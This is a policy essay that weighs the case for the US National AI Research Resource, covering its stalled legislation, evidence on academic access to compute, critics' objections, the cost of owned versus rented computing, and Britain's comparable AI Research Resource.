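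In April, Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), another package that includes the NAIRR. The House sent it to seven committees, where it remained in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB8516* (2026).

But these packages date only from 2026, so they cannot explain the failure in 2024 or most of the wait since. They also did not stop the House Science Committee from approving the NAIRR bill separately. In July the draft's provisions on advanced AI became a separate bill as well (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Leaders might still hold back a popular measure like the NAIRR to attract votes for a larger AI deal. There is no direct evidence that they have done so, but in mid-September *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported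 that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

Attachment to a larger bill can also help the NAIRR, as it did when the defence bill created the Task Force. If the CREATE AI Act were part of a similar bill, it would not have to compete for floor time on its own. If it has not passed before 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a third time and win new committee votes.

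## Do the arguments for it hold up?

Advocates have defended the NAIRR on two main grounds, democratization and national competitiveness. The democratization argument runs as follows:

1. Much important AI research needs large amounts of compute and data.
2. Few researchers outside large companies and the richest universities can afford them.
3. If the government supplied both, more kinds of people would do AI research, and they would study a wider range of questions.
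4. Therefore the government should supply both.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the wider research would be worth its cost. In the HAI-commissioned white paper *Building a National AI Research Resource*, Ho, King and colleagues (2021) presented the resource as a way to give "a greater range of voices" the computing and data that AI research requires.

The competitiveness argument has different premises:

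1. American leadership in AI depends on universities for ideas and trained people.
2. University research is declining because academics lack compute and data.
3. If the decline continues, rival countries will benefit, above all China.
4. Therefore the government should supply universities with compute and data.

The NSCAI put the worry in one sentence, which Ho and colleagues quote: "The consolidation of the AI industry threatens U.S. technological competitiveness."

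### Is compute what academics lack?

Academics have far less hardware than companies. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such models, identified none from academia. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing.

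The shift towards industry began earlier. OpenAI compiled a list of 15 well-known advances from 2012 to 2018 to show the importance of computing power. Ho and colleagues point out that only four came from academic institutions, none of them after 2014. But counts like these probably overstate the decline of university research, because they favour large models. They would leave out a new theorem, a better test or a method for inspecting someone else's model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that not all academic AI research needs large-scale compute.

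It is less clear that compute is the main constraint on researchers. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, in which more than 500 respondents were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about compute. Academics and industry researchers differed little. Respondents who already used a lot of compute were the exception, and wanted more of it.

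Many respondents still considered compute important. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, reports in its summary of the survey, *The AI innovation race*, that 59 percent considered compute the main driver of AI progress over the previous ten years, but only 40 percent expected it to be over the next ten. More than three-quarters cited insufficient computing power as a reason for revising projects. The firm also relays CSET's caution that researchers may overrate their own importance.

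The survey is also old. It took place in June and July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, according to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*. Researchers also adapt to the compute they have. Someone with four GPUs learns to choose projects that need only four, and may then truthfully report that hiring is the bigger problem. The survey is good evidence that compute is not the only bottleneck, but weak evidence that academics have enough of it today.

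Newer studies have looked at publications rather than opinions. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, tended to receive more citations when their authors had more computing. It recommended shared and affordable facilities. But strong research groups attract both GPUs and citations, so the correlation does not show that giving a weaker group more GPUs would make its work more influential. A later study of language-processing papers reached the conclusion in its title, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026).

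Past use of public supercomputers casts doubt on the third premise, that public provision would widen participation. American researchers could already apply for time on these machines. Yet from 2014 to 2023 about 71 percent of the users came from R1 universities, the most research-intensive class, and those users took roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* This may be fair, since R1 universities also employ many of the scientists who need supercomputers, but it suggests that opening a machine to everyone is not enough to change who uses it.

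A lack of outreach does not fully explain the concentration either. XSEDE, the network through which NSF then shared many of its machines, had more than 700 "Campus Champions" at over 300 institutions, who helped their colleagues get access. Ho and colleagues proposed giving every eligible faculty researcher a basic allocation automatically, with a competition only for larger amounts, much as Canada's national computing service already did. The NAIRR pilot requires an application even for modest projects. An automatic allocation would help academics who have little time to write proposals, but they would still need time for the research and people to do it with.

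### What $375 million a year could buy

Under the Task Force's plan, the NAIRR would have spent $375 million a year on computing and other resources. According to a figure cited by Ho and colleagues, five large technology companies together spent $80 billion on research and development in 2018, an average of $16 billion each. At that rate, one company would have spent the NAIRR's annual resource budget in less than nine days. The companies' figure covers all their research and development, not just AI, but it predates the current AI boom.

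Summit, the Energy Department supercomputer that was the world's fastest when completed in 2018, cost $200 million. The Oak Ridge centre that housed it requested $225 million to run all its systems in 2021. Buying one such machine and running one such centre for a year would have cost more than the $375 million.

A fixed budget would also fall further behind each year. The computing used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. If that continued, the largest training runs would grow about 28-fold in the two years between rounds of NAIRR purchases. The plan's trillion-parameter machine might have let academics train a model near the frontier once, but they could not have kept up after that.

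The sum would still pay for a lot of research that does not require the largest models. Academics could adapt existing open models to new uses, train small models from scratch, test how models fail and apply AI to problems in biology or climate science. They could also run controlled comparisons, like the University of Washington's study of backdoors. They could not train models that rival the leading commercial ones, or check findings that appear only at that scale.

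Public computing on this scale would not close the gap with industry, which limits the democratization argument. But it could give many more researchers enough computing power to do useful work, and some of that work would differ from what companies choose to do. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found private AI research less diverse in its topics than academic research. They also give the example of RoseTTAFold, an open-source program for predicting protein structures. A group led by University of Washington scientists built it after Google's sister company DeepMind announced its own system, AlphaFold.

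### University research and national advantage

The evidence for the competitiveness argument is more indirect. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that 82 percent of the algorithms in use today came from universities and non-profit groups with government funding. They also quote the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers, who found it difficult to estimate an average return below $4 for every dollar spent on innovation. These figures support public funding of research in general, but they don't show that the research depended on large computers, and much of it must have been done without them.

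Advocates also point to the shift of new AI PhDs from academia to industry. In 2011 new AI PhDs in the United States were about as likely to enter academia as industry. Ten years later two-thirds went into industry and less than a quarter into academia. But a graduate who leaves Stanford for an American company still contributes to American AI. The country loses only if too few people remain to teach the next generation or to do basic research that companies neglect. That could well happen, but the effects would take time to show. Free computing might persuade some academics to stay, but it would not raise their salaries, and Ho and colleagues describe salaries in industry as far higher.

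Universities publish most of their research, so Chinese laboratories can use it too. The Senate's CREATE AI Act would keep Chinese government employees off the NAIRR's computers, but it could not stop them from reading the resulting papers. Any national advantage must therefore come mainly from the people universities train and from American companies' ability to use new ideas sooner. Both are plausible sources of advantage, but the figures above do not measure them.

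Even if academic research gives the United States an advantage, the NAIRR may not be the best way to support it. The same premises could justify more doctoral fellowships, higher academic pay or easier immigration for researchers. CSET's survey suggests that spending on people might do more. Musser (2023), its lead author, argued in The Hill that policy should fit the AI field as a whole and not just a few unusual language models. Musser acknowledged that buying GPUs can be politically easier than the alternatives, which may be contentious or slow to show results.

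The needs of science as a whole make a better case for more public computing. *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, a 2026 National Academies report requested by NSF, describes both the number of researchers who rely on shared computing and the cost of the hardware as rising faster than public investment. This supports spending on the kind of machines the NAIRR uses, whether or not it helps the United States stay ahead of China. It also raises the question of how much of that spending should be for AI.

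### The objections of AI Now and Data & Society

The fullest criticism of the NAIRR came in October 2021, while the Task Force was still at work. AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, urged the Task Force to reconsider the whole idea. Their main objection was that the government would have to license the infrastructure from the companies that already dominated AI. They called the proposal "a tacit endorsement of a massive investment in large tech companies" and predicted it would make those companies harder to regulate.

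They had some grounds for this. Etchemendy, HAI's co-director, had told *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because the machines would be out of date within a few years. HAI also had a stake. Ho and colleagues disclosed that the institute received money and cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, and that Stanford had lobbied for the Task Force bill. Still, in their white paper they found that owning machines was cheaper than renting them and recommended a trial of public infrastructure, which went against Etchemendy's view and those donors' likely interests.

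Ho, King and two co-authors replied to the critics in *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, published in The Hill. They argued that companies already dominated AI research and that doing nothing would only increase those companies' power. They said the government could pay for commercial cloud credits at first while it built public computing for the longer term.

Events have partly answered the objection. The critics saw no plausible way to provide the computing independently of the large platform companies in the short or medium term, but the pilot's first 35 projects all ran on public machines. The companies have since contributed mostly donations, so the government has not paid them the large sums the critics feared. But donated credits can still accustom researchers to a company's tools. Public supercomputers also need chips from a concentrated industry, as Ho and colleagues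 acknowledged, so public ownership reduces dependence on the cloud companies much more than on the chipmakers.

The second objection was that the NAIRR's supporters defined AI research too narrowly. AI Now Institute and Data & Society pointed to work on AI's effects by lawyers, anthropologists, historians and community groups, little of which needs a supercomputer. They wanted the money spent on scholarships, on fellowships that would place social researchers in federal agencies, and on public forums where the people most affected by AI could influence its use. Ho and co-authors answered that the resource would also serve the social sciences and humanities, and would let more people audit AI systems. That is a fair reply for a sociologist who wants to test a hiring algorithm, but it does not address the needs of a community group that collects testimony, or show that computing would do more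 good than fellowships.

The critics also worried that sharing government data can expose people, even when the records are anonymised. The two institutes saw no established practice for sharing such data safely, so they asked the Task Force to pause until one existed. In The Hill, Ho and co-authors promised to open data "in a privacy-preserving fashion" and gave the example of satellite images. The government charged about $600 for each image until 2008, and making them free produced an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion a year in benefits. But a satellite image of a forest carries much less risk than a medical record, so the example does not answer the objection. The white paper gave a better answer by proposing to match access to the sensitivity of the data and begin with low- and moderate-risk datasets. The NAIRR's secure zone is still exploratory, so neither the danger nor the promised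 benefit has been tested much.

Finally, the two institutes accused supporters of feeding a "tech cold war" story, in which any attempt to regulate American companies appears to help China. HAI never really answered this. Its white paper starts from the premise that the country should maintain its leadership in AI, and the article in The Hill doesn't address the accusation. Someone who rejects that premise can still accept the democratization argument. But the criticism gives supporters a reason not to rely too heavily on competition with China in making their case, since the rhetoric could help defeat other policies that many of them favour.

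The institutes also raised wider harms, including biased models and carbon emissions. Ho and colleagues conceded that training GPT-3 had emitted the equivalent of about 552 tons of carbon dioxide, roughly 35 times an average American's yearly total. They replied that academics need access to AI systems to study such harms independently. That argument justifies access for research on the harms, but not for every other project that would use the machines.

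### Owning or renting

Supporters of free markets made the opposite criticism. According to an HAI article in The Hill, they thought the government was doing too much and wanted private companies to supply academics with cloud credits. This would have clear advantages, because the data centres already exist, the companies maintain them and many researchers know the software. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) recommends the cloud for projects that need a lot of computing for a short time, such as training a model that is cheap to run afterwards.

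The main drawback is the price. Ho and colleagues compared Summit with similar rented hardware from Amazon and collected several earlier comparisons:

| Owned system | Rented from | Cost of renting, relative to owning |
|---|---|---|
| Summit, in constant use for five years | Amazon | 7.5 times |
| Summit, with widely fluctuating use | Amazon | 2.8 times |
| Purdue University, five years | Amazon, Microsoft or Google | 2.7, 3.2 or 5.5 times |
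| Indiana University's Big Red II | Amazon, three-year reservation | 2.5 times |
| Virginia Tech, five years | Amazon | 8.8 times |
| Canada's national service, 2016 | Commercial clouds | 4 to 10 times |

The Summit estimates assume a 10 percent discount, which one large university had negotiated. The government would need an 88 percent discount for renting to cost the same as owning under constant use. By the same arithmetic, it would need a discount of about 68 percent under fluctuating use.

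The savings from owning depend heavily on how busy the machines are, because an owner pays for idle hours and a renter need not. If the hourly rental price stayed the same, the 7.5-fold difference would disappear only if researchers used the machines no more than about 13 percent of the time. In April 2025 the pilot's users took up 80 percent of its partners' resources. That is not quite the same measure, but it suggests enough demand to make owning cheaper.

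These figures date from 2021 or earlier, and prices and chips have changed since. The Summit estimate may also omit some running costs. A new supercomputer takes about two years to build, and the Energy Department has typically replaced its machines after about seven years. Ho and colleagues therefore recommended renting computing power immediately through an expanded CloudBank, an NSF programme that gives researchers access to commercial clouds, while testing public machines for the longer term.

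NSF has kept both options open. It awarded $20 million to expand CloudBank (Smith, 2025, *NSF to Provide Expanded Cloud Computing Access for Scientific Research*), which now covers Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to NSF's programme for sharing research computing (ACCESS, 2026). The free-market critics were right that renting is the quickest way to start and suits occasional users, but the evidence favours public ownership for steady demand on the scale of the Task Force's plan.

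### Evidence from Britain

Britain has tried public ownership on a larger scale. Its AI Research Resource began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, which serve academics, public bodies and companies. In November 2026 the government published an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultants judged the early stages a success and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Researchers from 43 universities had run 414 projects. About two-fifths of users said access had led to new products, services or other innovations.

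The evaluation weakens the claim that governments cannot build useful AI computers quickly. It is also relevant to Etchemendy's fear of obsolescence, because Isambard-AI and Dawn aged over a year but did not become useless. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

It is weaker evidence that the research was worth the money. Users who received free computing had reason to praise it, and their answers cannot show what they would have achieved without it. A companion study estimated a return of £6 for every pound of Britain's public spending on AI computing, but this is a central estimate for the country's investments more broadly, not a measured return on the two machines. The democratization argument depends on the resource reaching people who previously lacked computing, and the number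 of universities does not show whether it did.

During the period London Economics studied, the machines had enough capacity for everyone who wanted to use them. Demand has since begun to strain that capacity as the government also offers time to start-ups. Britain has committed £1 billion to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030, according to *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. But Technopolis, another consultancy, forecasts that demand for AI computing will grow roughly thirtyfold by 2031, Salmon reports. If that is even roughly right, the operators of a public resource that starts with spare capacity will soon have to choose among its users.
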